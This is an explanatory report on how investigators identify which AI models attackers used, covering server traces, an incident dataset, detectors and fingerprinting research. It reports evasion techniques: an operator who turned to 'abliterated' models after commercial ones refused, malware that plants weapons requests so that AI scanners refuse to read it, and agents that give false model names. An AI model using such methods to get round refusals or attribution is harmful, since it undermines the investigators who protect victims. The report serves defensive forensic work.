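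Attackers can put misleading material in the same places. SiliconANGLE reports that one criminal group's password-stealing program drops files into hidden folders called ".claude" and ".cursor", where they look like files that a developer's AI tools normally leave. A suspicious file in such a folder therefore doesn't prove that an AI put it there. Some malware also contains extreme requests to a language model about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make defenders' AI scanners refuse to read the file. An investigator could mistake these requests for the attacker's own prompts.

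Access keys and network calls can help identify the company running the model. LAMEHUG, a program that Russian state-sponsored hackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025, contained no prewritten attack commands and requested them from a language model while it ran. Malware like this has to contact a model, and it usually carries an access key that may lead to an account. If the model is on a provider's servers, the victim's network log may also contain the provider's address. But connections to AI companies are normal in an office where half the staff use chatbots.

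An attacker may also run a model inside the victim's systems, so that calls to it never leave those systems. Google suspects one China-linked group of installing open-weight models in cloud systems it had broken into, where model providers can't monitor its prompts. Investigators then have no provider records to examine, but they may find a copy of the model on the victim's servers.

### Why attackers' servers are so often open

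Investigators get many direct traces from servers that attackers have failed to secure. ARTEX, an open-source harness for testing network security, was released in July 2026 and became popular with hackers that autumn. Its control page was open to the internet by default, and McCarthy and Ramati found that many operators left it open and kept the original password. Wiz could study one attack from both the attacker's and the victim's side because the operator's logs had leaked.

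The developers' code-sharing page for ARTEX later disappeared, but copies kept spreading. Researchers have counted 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages by network address, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). This doesn't mean there are 8,427 attackers, since one operator can use several addresses and legitimate testers use such tools too. But the count suggests there is a lot of evidence to find, at least while operators stay careless.

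Finding ARTEX identifies neither the operator nor the model. Hundreds of modified copies exist, and McCarthy and Ramati warn that attacks with the tool come from many unrelated people. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes ARTEX as a layer that drives whichever language model its operator connects.

In the attacks on South Korean financial companies in September and October 2026, the recovered files are better evidence of which models were used than a general description of ARTEX users. CrowdStrike identified the tool from configuration files and session histories on the operators' servers. Vehent describes the recent ARTEX campaigns as relying on mid-range open-weight models. But the attacker's open folders in the Korean case also held session histories and memory files from Claude, Anthropic's closed model, according to a report mentioned in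 Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026).

### How investigators named the models

CrowdStrike named models most precisely in its study of four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. Bot Mutiny, which summarises WIRED's account of the study, reports that all four had left their AI systems openly accessible on web servers. The researchers could therefore read which models the groups were using:

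- A group working in Spanish and English, which broke into at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care, used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Claude Code agent supervised the attack and another carried it out.
- A Chinese-speaking group that broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, and also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat.

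The other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking, had simpler harnesses but still got into several targets. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that engineering complexity was not the main obstacle to running such campaigns. The complexity of an attack system is therefore not a reliable sign of whether AI was involved.

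The model named in the traces may not be the one that answered the Chinese-speaking group, which reached Claude through a reselling service in China and had other AI tools as a fallback. A setting that names Claude Opus 4.8 records which model the operator requested. A different model would have answered if the reseller substituted a cheaper one or the fallback took over. Anthropic's records could settle this, but the company did not comment to WIRED before publication.

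CrowdStrike's later report on Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, was less specific. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 200 organisations. One ARTEX control server attacked targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The server intermittently exposed its tools, target files and agent transcripts, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts while they were accessible. The summary of CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek but identifies the other model only as "another commercial LLM". Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, the name also doesn't show where the model was running. No government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings when Bot Mutiny wrote about them.

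In another attack, the security company Acronis could examine the attacker's whole system, which is unusual. Acronis' *BOSSAI* (2026) describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The operator built the system with commercial models, but they repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. Chinese open models from commercial developers also refused, and some responded with lectures on the law. The operator then switched to locally run "abliterated" models, which are copies altered to stop them refusing.

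Acronis could therefore use the records to distinguish the models that helped prepare the attacks from those that carried them out. No provider could have switched off the local models, but the commercial providers may have held the operator's account details and a series of rejected requests for hacking help, which investigators can use to trace an attacker even when the model refused to attack.

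In all these cases, investigators could name models because they had read the attacker's own files. Bitdefender had no such access and could not name one. Careless attackers are therefore overrepresented in what is known. If an operator locks the control server and deletes the session histories, the victim has only the attacker's behaviour to examine, which may be why nobody has published a comparable account of a careful attacker.

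### How often investigators name a model

The best available count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public dataset of cyberattacks in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 attacks since January 2023, and 177 of them were from 2026. Its compilers grade the evidence of AI use like this:

| Grade | Evidence required | Attacks |
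|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence, such as recovered prompts, provider records or malware that calls a model | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from what the attacker left, such as code that looks machine-written | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim | 33 |

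The distinction between "confirmed" and "strong" roughly matches the distinction between direct traces and inference. If the suspected cases count as inference, about half the attacks fall into each category.

Reports name a model in 119 of the 289 attacks, or 41%. At least 27 of the 146 attacks with the top grade, "confirmed", have no named model, so it is possible to be sure that an attacker used AI without knowing which model.

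The 41% does not estimate the chance of naming the model in a new incident. The compilers warn that they count published reports, which reflect what people noticed and wrote up. The count omits attacks that left no sign of AI or whose victims kept quiet. Security vendors write many of the reports and have a commercial reason to publish striking AI cases. The rise from 80 attacks in 2025 to 177 in most of 2026 probably reflects both more attacks and more people looking for them.

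Some of the bias raises the share of incidents in which the model is named, because the dataset includes misuse that AI companies discovered on their own services. For example, the five entries for February 2024 all concern hacking groups that used ChatGPT, and all have the top grade. Identifying a model from a victim's logs is harder, so the success rate for such investigations is probably well below 41%. The dataset also records what investigators eventually learned, which may have come too late to help stop the attack.

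Few of the findings have independent support. Two or more independent publishers reported on only 57 of the 289 attacks. A single independent publisher reported on 201, and the remaining 31 were known only through an incident database. "Confirmed" therefore often means that one organisation with good access reported what it saw. That is usually enough to justify defensive action, but a court or a foreign government might want to see the evidence.

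The attacks in the dataset also vary in how much the AI did. It only assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran on its own in 25. The share of attacks in which AI did some of the work itself is rising quickly, from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026.

### Fraud, and detectors of AI-made text and media

When the harm happens outside a computer network, the victim may have very little evidence to examine. For example, a fraudster might call a pensioner using an AI-generated imitation of a grandson's voice. The model ran somewhere else, the fraudster has the prompts and the account, and the audio is lost unless somebody recorded the call.

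*AI Hacking Incidents* grades the evidence that AI was used in voice and video frauds, and the evidence is sometimes good enough to confirm it. The paper grades a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice in April 2023 as only "suspected", and does the same for an attempt to impersonate the head of Ferrari in July 2024. It grades a face-swapping fraud in the Chinese city of Baotou as "strong". The fraud against the engineering firm Arup, whose Hong Kong office was deceived in a fake video meeting in January 2024, is "confirmed".

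If a text or recording survives, an investigator can run it through a detector, which estimates whether a machine made it. Detectors miss some AI-made material and flag some that humans made. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews the research on text and finds high rates of false alarms for people who write English as a second language. This is a serious defect in fraud cases, where an honest customer and a foreign fraudster may both be writing in a second language. Simple tricks, such as replacing some letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, can also defeat detectors.

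The error rate in detecting AI-written text varies with the writer, the language, the model and any attempt at disguise, so it is hard to give a current figure that would hold for the next suspicious email. The same is true of images, video and cloned voices, where recording quality also matters. A seller's accuracy figure is of little use unless the test material resembled the material in the case.

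Even a detector with a good score can mislead when AI-made material is rare. In a made-up example, a bank receives 10,000 complaints, of which 100 are AI-written, and its detector catches 90% of the AI-written complaints but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. The detector would flag 90 complaints correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 85% of the flagged complaints would come from human writers. If most of the complaints were AI-written, the flags would usually be right, but they would be weaker evidence of dishonesty, because honest customers also use chatbots to write letters.

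Courts are likely to ask about a detector's error rate. Mikros explains that a method's known or potential error rate is one factor in the Daubert standard, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit expert evidence. A responder can reasonably preserve a recording or investigate further because a detector flagged it, but should be reluctant to accuse anyone on that basis. A positive result also would not identify the model.

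### Attacks planned with a chatbot

A chatbot's part in a physical attack may be over before the attack begins. For example, an arsonist might ask a chatbot when a warehouse is likely to be empty and how its alarm works. Investigators who search the ruins will find traces of petrol and perhaps footprints, but nothing that came from the chatbot.

The conversation may still exist on the arsonist's phone or in the provider's records, but investigators would need a suspect before they knew whose phone to search. The police would then find the person by ordinary means and discover the model's role afterwards, if at all, which reverses the usual order of a cyber investigation. Unless the provider itself notices the conversation, the model's involvement can't help anyone identify the attacker or prevent a second fire.

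Establishing AI involvement is much easier when the person harmed was the one using the model. If a chatbot has encouraged someone's delusions, the conversation is probably on that person's phone or in their account, under the product's name. Unless someone has deleted it, the family can read and preserve it without a security firm's help.

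## Can a model be identified from its outputs alone?

When investigators have neither the attacker's files nor a provider's records, they may have some of what the model wrote, such as a phishing email, a chat with a fraudster or a script. In several studies, researchers have identified the right model from such output more than 95% of the time. But they usually had plenty of text from a single model that was on their list of candidates, and investigators of a real incident can't count on any of these conditions.

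### Why models differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities depend on how the model divides text into tokens, which text it learned from and how its developer trained it afterwards. Two models that can both write a given sentence are rarely equally likely to write it.

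Even a trivial question can help identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o varied between 37, 42 and 57. A single answer of 42 would be a reason to suspect Qwen3-Max, but GPT-4o could easily have given it too, whereas thirty answers would be enough to tell the two apart.

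A measurable pattern like this, which helps distinguish one model from others, is called a model fingerprint. Ordinary prose contains many such patterns in its vocabulary, punctuation and sentence openings. Models with a common origin tend to have similar patterns, so a fingerprint usually identifies a model family more reliably than an exact version.

### Active and passive methods

An active method puts chosen questions to a live system, whereas a passive method has to use output that already exists. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacking agents, describes a further difficulty, called blindness. The victim of an AI intruder often never sees the model's text, only its effects, such as the requests that reach the victim's servers.

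Investigators can use an active method only if they can question the suspect system. This is possible with a fraudulent chatbot that is still talking to victims, or with a company's malfunctioning assistant. It usually isn't possible with an intruder's agent, because the agent takes its instructions from its harness and the victim has no way to send it a question. Hugging Face, for example, had a long log but no way to question the agent. Questioning a suspect system can also backfire, since an operator who notices odd messages may shut it down or change the model.

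In most intrusions, then, investigators have to rely on passive methods. Active methods are more useful against fraud and for checking which model a company or reseller is really running.

### Questioning a live system

Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't work reliably. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few of the models tested correctly stated their own name or origin. Some named a competitor, probably because their training text included answers written by that competitor's model. For example, the open model SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

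LLMmap, the tool they built, gets round this by comparing whole patterns of answers:

1. It sends the system eight fixed queries. The researchers picked them from a pool of about 50, which included questions about the model's creator, harmful requests meant to provoke a refusal, ethical questions and garbled mixtures of languages.
2. It converts each query and its answer into a list of numbers that represents their meaning and style.
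3. A small neural network compares the combined result with those of 42 known model versions and picks the best match.

A model's false answer about its identity can be as useful for identifying it as a true one. Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi, so the mistake helps to distinguish them.

LLMmap identified the right model version 95.3% of the time with eight queries and about 90% with three. The tests used system prompts and settings that were not in its training data, which makes the result more convincing. It was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with closely related models such as a fine-tuned copy.

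A second test is closer to what an investigator would face as new models come out. The researchers left one model out of the training and added its fingerprint to the database only afterwards. Accuracy fell to 81%.

LLMmap is now mainly of historical interest, since the 42 model versions it covers date from 2024 or earlier. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran it on a newer collection of models to rank the possible parents of each suspect model. It put the right parent first in 5 of 22 cases and among the first three in 11. Finding a model's parent is harder than recognising a model already on the list, so this doesn't refute the original 95% result, but it is a good reason not to quote that figure for today's models.

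#### One-word answers

Bruckner's method requires only one-word answers, but many of them. He posed ten small tasks, such as naming a random city or flipping a coin, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 questions. Most models answered each question 30 times. He measured how far apart two models' answer frequencies were on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common), and averaged the result over the questions. For a typical question, two batches of answers from the same model were 0.075 apart, and batches from different models were 0.489 apart.

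His main test checks whether a system is the model it is claimed to be. The verifier needs answers from a trusted copy of that model and accepts the claim if the distance between those answers and the system's is small enough. A stricter threshold accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones. When the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, each was 7.3% across 165 models using all 40 questions. With 16 questions asked 15 times each (240 queries), the error rate was 9.5%.

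Accuracy was 59.5% on the harder task of placing an unknown model in its family, compared with 18.4% for guessing. Investigators could use such a result to decide which company to contact first, but they would need a second candidate in case the result was wrong.

The 7.3% figure also makes the test look somewhat better than it is, because the genuine comparisons used two halves of a single collection, gathered over the same period. Accuracy drops when the trusted copy runs with a different hosting company. Given one genuine and one impostor comparison, the genuine one scored as closer 97% of the time under the original conditions, but only 88% of the time across hosts. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before they answer, including OpenAI's o-series and some other flagship models.

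The method suits an auditor checking a reseller better than a responder dealing with a criminal. One vendor marketed an endpoint as its own proprietary model, but the endpoint's answers were as close to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two batches from the same model usually are to each other. Bruckner reports this as a statistical finding, not an accusation of fraud. A fraudster's chatbot posing as a person, however, might not answer 240 requests for a random colour, and its operator would probably notice them.

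#### Ordinary conversation

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) presents a method for the fraudster's case. A "detective" agent chats with the suspect about everyday matters and steers the conversation without asking anything that looks like a test. A simple classifier then examines the suspect's words, character sequences, punctuation and message lengths. It identified the right model 98% of the time from a few turns of conversation.

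The classifier only had to choose among six models, so even a random guess would be right a sixth of the time. Most of the models were small by current standards: two sizes of GPT-OSS, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on dialogues from the same artificial collection, which covered 70 topics and 40 system prompts. They could not check its accuracy on real scammers because nobody knew which models the scammers were using.

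Their second method may be more useful in practice because it does not need a list of models. It compares two conversations and estimates whether they came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. Given a matching pair and a non-matching pair whose agents differed only in their system prompts, it rated the matching pair higher 77% of the time, and 94% when it had 50 conversations from each agent. On real conversations with suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, the figure was 81% after the researchers removed repeated messages. Police could use this method to link several complaints to one operation and pool the evidence, though it would not reveal the developer.

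### Working from recorded text

The most thorough test of a passive method is Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *READER*. They gave 500 prompts to 100 models, half of them running locally and half hosted, and collected 50,000 responses. The prompts resemble requests to a software agent, such as finding the cause of a failed build or removing a password from a code repository. Their method has three steps:

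1. A separate language model, which the researchers do not modify, reads the suspect response. As it reads, it produces a long list of numbers for every token.
2. READER averages these lists over the whole response, and also measures how they shift from its beginning to its end. The two results together are the fingerprint.
3. A classifier trained on known responses turns the fingerprint into a probability for each of the 100 candidates. If there are several responses, READER averages the logarithms of these probabilities and picks the candidate with the highest score.

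The third step is why more text helps so much. If each response is independent evidence that makes model A three times as likely as model B, ten responses together make A about 59,000 times as likely (3^10). READER was right 50.4% of the time from one response and 96.2% from 100. LLMmap, adapted to the same recorded text, was right 21.2% and 52.2% of the time.

The researchers then kept the trained system as it was and changed the evidence. In each case it had 100 responses to work with, and guessing would be right 1% of the time:

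| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full responses to software-agent requests | 96.2% |
| The same responses, cut to 64 tokens (about 50 words) | 50.5% |
| The same responses, cut to 32 tokens | 15.9% |
| Full responses to mathematical problems | 33.0% |

These losses are severe, since READER misidentified the model about half the time even with a hundred fragments of 64 tokens, which is several thousand words. Some of the loss might be avoidable, because Liu and colleagues did not retrain the classifier on short or mathematical text. An investigator with a few days and a good list of suspect models could collect suitable samples from each and retrain it, but someone responding to an attack in progress would have to use an existing classifier.

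Given 100 full responses, READER's best version made 19 errors in 500 decisions, and every error confused two models from the same family. Investigators who only want to know which developer to contact could tolerate these errors. A developer with dozens of model versions would still have to work out which one was involved.

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to identify only the family of the model that wrote a text, choosing among GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They adapt one language model separately to each family's writing, then calculate how probable the text is under each adapted version. They limit how much any single token can count so that one unusual word doesn't decide the result.

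On texts of 90 to 220 words, Ko and colleagues' method was 99.7% accurate when the model versions and topics were familiar, and 98.0% accurate when the topics were new. When they trained it on the oldest version of each model family and tested it on three others, accuracy fell to 84.3%, or 74.3% when the topics were also new. The method beat every rival they tested, but in that last case it would still have pointed investigators to the wrong developer for about one text in four.

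Attackers' scripts may be easier to trace to a model than their emails. Mikros describes a classifier that distinguished programs written by closely related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with more than 97% accuracy. The researchers had 32,000 AI-written programs, whereas an investigator may have one script that a person has since edited. Mikros also cites a study of 18 languages in which attribution methods became less accurate on unfamiliar writing systems or language families. A tool trained only on English would therefore be a poor choice for identifying the model behind phishing emails in Greek.

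### When the true model is missing from the list

Every method that identifies a model compares the evidence with a reference set, the models whose fingerprints the investigator already has. Most accuracy figures apply only when the true model is in that set. If it isn't, a classifier that must choose from the set will pick the wrong model, perhaps with high confidence.

The unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion would have caused this problem. Matching it to another OpenAI model would at least have identified the right company, but Ko and colleagues' results suggest that even such a match is uncertain for an unfamiliar version. Private models and altered copies of open ones cause the same problem.

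The obvious remedy is to include "none of these" as a possible result. LLMmap has an extra step for this, which correctly classified models as in or out of its database about 82% of the time. READER has no such step, which Liu and colleagues list among its limitations.

Requiring a minimum level of confidence only partly solves the problem. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested this approach on 27 image generators, leaving ten at a time off the classifier's list. The test rejected an image as unknown if the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold set to accept 95% of images from the listed generators. It failed to reject most images from three of the omitted generators (Midjourney 6, DALL·E 3 and Grok-2) because the classifier confidently attributed them to another source. When Midjourney 6 was left out, the newer Midjourney 7 was still on the list.

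A test for unknown models can also miss a model that is easy to recognise when it is in the reference set. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, identified 14 models from the way they browse websites. Seed 2.0 Lite was the easiest to recognise, but when the researchers removed it from the reference set, their test for unknown models did worse than chance on it in three of the four sets of tasks. For most models, the test was only slightly better than chance.

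A method that scores well on the models in its reference set may still fail to notice a model outside it. Anyone relying on a match should ask which models the set included, when it was last updated, and how the method performed on models outside it.

### How much a match proves

Even with a complete list, a very accurate test can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a test recognises the right model 98% of the time and wrongly matches any other model 2% of the time. There are 50 equally likely candidates, and the test reports a match with model A. The probability that A really wrote the text is:

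0.98 / (0.98 + 49 × 0.02) = 50%

If the investigator tests the text against all 50 candidates, they should expect about one false match alongside the true one, because the 2% error rate applies to each of the 49 other models.

A second independent match with A changes the picture:

0.98² / (0.98² + 49 × 0.02²) = 98%

The second test is hard to make independent, though. Two programs that analyze the same email respond to many of the same words. If an operator has told the model to write in short, cheerful sentences, both programs may misidentify it as a model that writes that way by default. Buying the second program from another company doesn't help much if it makes the same mistake. If the second test repeats every false match of the first, the probability stays at 50%.

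The table shows how the result depends on the circumstances. The figures are calculations from the invented error rates, not measurements.

| Situation | After one match | After two matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 candidates, independent tests | 50% | 98% |
| 50 candidates, but the second test repeats half of the first test's false matches | 50% | 66% |
| 51 equally likely candidates, one of them an unlisted close relative that also matches as model A 98% of the time | 33% | 49% |
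| Two candidates, independent tests | 98% | Over 99.9% |

An unlisted close relative is a serious problem because more tests of the same kind can't rule it out. Even after a tenth match, the probability that the model is A would be no higher than 50%, since the relative would have produced the same ten matches.

Fingerprints are much more useful once other evidence has shortened the list of candidate models. If an access key leads to a company that offers two models, a single fingerprint match is enough to choose between them with reasonable confidence. The server name that Hugging Face found would have narrowed the search in this way, and it doesn't depend on writing style. An investigator who wants a second piece of evidence should therefore look for something similar before running another test on the same text.

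READER similarly assumes that responses are independent when it adds them up. Its test responses came from separate requests, but an agent's successive messages share a task, a harness and a growing history. A hundred messages from one long session may therefore provide less evidence than READER's 96.2% suggests.

### Commands, clicks and tool calls

Most tests so far have used prose, but the victim of an intrusion mainly has commands and network requests. A command to list the files in a folder may be two characters long, and every model writes it the same way. Researchers have begun to test this kind of evidence, with mixed results.

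Trace, a method that identifies the model family behind a hacking agent from the commands the agent runs on a decoy server, has the best reported accuracy, at 98% of sessions. But as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues point out, it was tested on seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario. The test did not measure how well Trace would distinguish two versions of Claude or recognise the same model doing a different job.

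Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify models from agents' clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and timing. When all the agents used the same harness, scores for individual models ranged from about 45% to 96%, where 100% means no missed or mistaken identifications. The classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance on agents in a different harness. Training on both harnesses restored most of it, with average scores of 74% to 81%, but a victim seldom knows which harness the attacker is using, and the attacker may have written it.

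*AgentTrace* (2026) describes an active test that identifies a model from how it handles tools with strict input rules. The examiner gives the agent text that is awkward to copy into a tool call and watches how the model repairs the errors. This could expose a company that secretly substituted one model for another. It wouldn't work on an intruder's agent, because the examiner has to be able to give the agent its task.

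Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues found a partial workaround for defenders who can't question an agent directly. They built decoy services that require the agent to write something before it gets what it requested. One decoy, for example, releases credentials only after the visitor has filed a plan and a written justification. This gives the defender useful text from the agent.

Across 15 models, this text and other behaviour identified the right one only 36% to 54% of the time, depending on the decoy and on how familiar the task and harness were. GLM-5.3 was especially hard to recognise, and Grok-4.6 was fairly easy. The study's much higher headline accuracy, 90% to 92%, comes mainly from asking for the model's name as part of the connection procedure. Agents often gave the right name, sometimes after trying several false ones. Asking for the name is useful against a careless operator, but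 it relies on the agent's own report, so a simple instruction to lie can defeat it.

Another decoy identifies the harness. It delays its reply to a request for 150 seconds and records whether and when the agent's software gives up. It also exposes several fake credentials, which different harnesses hide from the model in different ways. With these clues, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use 92% of the time. The decoys work only if the defender installed them before the attack and the intruder comes across them, so they can't help a victim who has only ordinary server logs from a past attack.

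A bigger gap is that LLMmap, READER and the decoy study all assume that one model produced the whole record. The Hugging Face intrusion involved two models, and two of the groups that CrowdStrike studied combined Claude with DeepSeek. A method that adds up evidence over a whole log would probably identify the model that wrote most of it and miss the others. Judging each command separately would avoid this, but each judgment would rest on only a few words.

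## What happens when the model has been modified or disguised?

The high accuracy figures for fingerprinting mostly come from tests on unmodified models whose output was not disguised. An attacker can alter a model before using it or disguise its output afterwards. Investigators who obtain an altered model's parameters can usually still trace it to the original model. If the only evidence is rewritten text, they will often name the wrong model, and a careful attacker can influence which one they name.

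### How one model becomes many

Hugging Face's platform hosts more than two million models, according to Cisco, and many of them are altered copies of others. Anyone can upload a copy and claim to have trained it from scratch, and often nobody checks. These are the main ways of turning one model into another:

| Change | What it involves | What the new model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training, which adjusts the parameters or adds a small set of new ones (an adapter) | Most of what the parent learned, but not necessarily its restraints |
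| Merging | Combining the parameters of several models | Something from each parent |
| Quantization | Storing the parameters less precisely to save memory | Almost everything |
| Pruning | Removing some parameters | The remaining parameters |
| Distillation | Training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" | Some of the teacher's behaviour, but not necessarily any of its parameters |

Whether a modified model is still "the same model" depends on what the responder is trying to do. A responder looking for an inherited flaw can treat a quantized copy as the same model, but one who wants access cut off needs to treat it as a different model, because the original developer may have no control over the copy.

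Responsibility also depends on how the model was changed. The original developer is the obvious party to ask about a flaw in a quantized copy. Someone who fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing requests, as with the "abliterated" models in the Taiwanese operator's system, bears more responsibility than the original developer. A merged model may have no single responsible developer, and the developer of a teacher model may not know that the student model exists. Investigators can give the parent model the same input, and if it produces the same harmful output, the flaw probably came from the parent.

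Commercial models can also be built from more than one developer's work. Cisco mentions Composer 2, a model from the maker of the code editor Cursor, which is partly built on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. If an agent running on Composer 2 caused harm, investigators might need to question both developers and the company hosting the model.

Knowing a model's ancestry can also help responders find other models at risk. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that malicious prompts designed for a base model work better on its descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. Cisco therefore recommends using lineage after an incident to decide which other models need review.

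### Testing descent with refusal vectors

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and this training leaves a pattern inside the network. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use that pattern to test whether one model descends from another:

1. They give the model about 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers as it reads a prompt, and they record the list at the last token.
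2. For each layer, they average the lists from the harmful prompts, average those from the harmless prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, called a refusal vector, which they scale to length 1.
3. They average these vectors over the middle 90% of the layers and scale the result to length 1 again. This is the model's fingerprint.

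Comparing two models means multiplying their fingerprints number by number and adding up the products. The total, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the fingerprints point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Real fingerprints have thousands of numbers, but if they had only two, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

Xu and Sheng applied this to popular derivatives of seven open-weight models:

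| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Original and quantized copy | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Original and copy with an adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Original and fine-tuned copy | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Original and merged model | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Two models altered to stop refusing | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Independently trained models | −0.02 to 0.03 |

The paper says ordinary derivatives score above 0.80, but every merged model in its results scored lower. Related models still scored much higher than unrelated ones. When 76 derivatives were compared with six possible parent families, the correct family always scored highest. Most of the derivatives' creators had publicly named the parent model, so this test does not show how well the method works when an owner is hiding a model's origin.

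Pruning lowered similarity scores much more. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 scored only about 0.3 against five other Llama descendants. A distilled model scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against the four other unpruned descendants, but this is weak evidence about distillation in general. DeepSeek made that model by training Llama's existing parameters on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, so it was a Llama descendant as well as a DeepSeek student. A student trained from scratch might show no similarity to its teacher.

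Two older methods that also require access to the model's internals were just as accurate on a smaller set of 48 derivatives. Xu and Sheng argue that a score near 0.5 from their method can also reveal that somebody has weakened the model's refusals. But the distilled model's scores were not much higher, so an investigator would need to check how the model responds to harmful requests.

Xu and Sheng checked for false matches by comparing eight independently trained models, which makes 28 pairs. They suggest treating any similarity below 0.2 as unrelated, and no pair came close to that threshold. The small sample makes this thin evidence, since even if the pairs were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 10%. The mathematics is more reassuring, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for such models, have a similarity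 that averages about 0.01 above or below zero, which is about what Xu and Sheng measured. A score of 0.5 between unrelated models would therefore be very surprising.

Deliberate disguise is a more serious concern, and Xu and Sheng did not test a disguise designed to defeat their method. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tested whether parameters still reveal a model's ancestry after someone rearranges the model without changing its answers. Several existing comparisons weakened or failed, but Thakur and Khoury's own score stayed the same. It also separated true descendants from distilled models without error. These tests used small networks, including GPT-2 from 2019. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that heavy fine-tuning can also weaken some parameter-based fingerprints. It presents a newer method whose scores stayed close to 1 on every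 fine-tuned model tested.

Most of these scores show that two models are related but not which is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (2026) infers the parent by using a third model from the same family. Suppose two people separately fine-tune one parent, and their changes point in unrelated directions. The paths from the parent to the two children then have a similarity of about 0. The paths from one child to the parent and to the other child both begin by undoing that child's training, so they overlap, with a similarity of about 0.71 if the two changes are equally large. The model from which the paths look unrelated is therefore probably the parent.

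All these parameter tests require a copy of the model. Investigators may have one if police seize the attacker's computer, or if the attacker installed the model on a victim's server. In most other cases they will have only its outputs.

### What Cisco found about country labels

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool released in 2026, compares models mainly by their parameters. Cisco tested it on 111 pairs of models, and it misclassified four, all of which involved extreme changes such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary.

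Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, used this tool to examine whether the nationality of a model's developer is a good guide to which earlier models it was built from. They studied Nemotron, a family of models published by the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's documentation shows that some Nemotron models started from the parameters of Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Others started from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA's own models.

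For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. They did this once with Cisco's tool and once with the company VAIL's tool, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs.

| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of closest models, by parameters (Cisco) | Qwen share of closest models, by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
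| NVIDIA's own models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both tools put the three groups in the order that NVIDIA's documentation predicts. Qwen ancestry therefore remained detectable after an American company had retrained and rebranded the models. Cisco and VAIL evaluated their own products, but the result is more credible because two quite different methods agreed.

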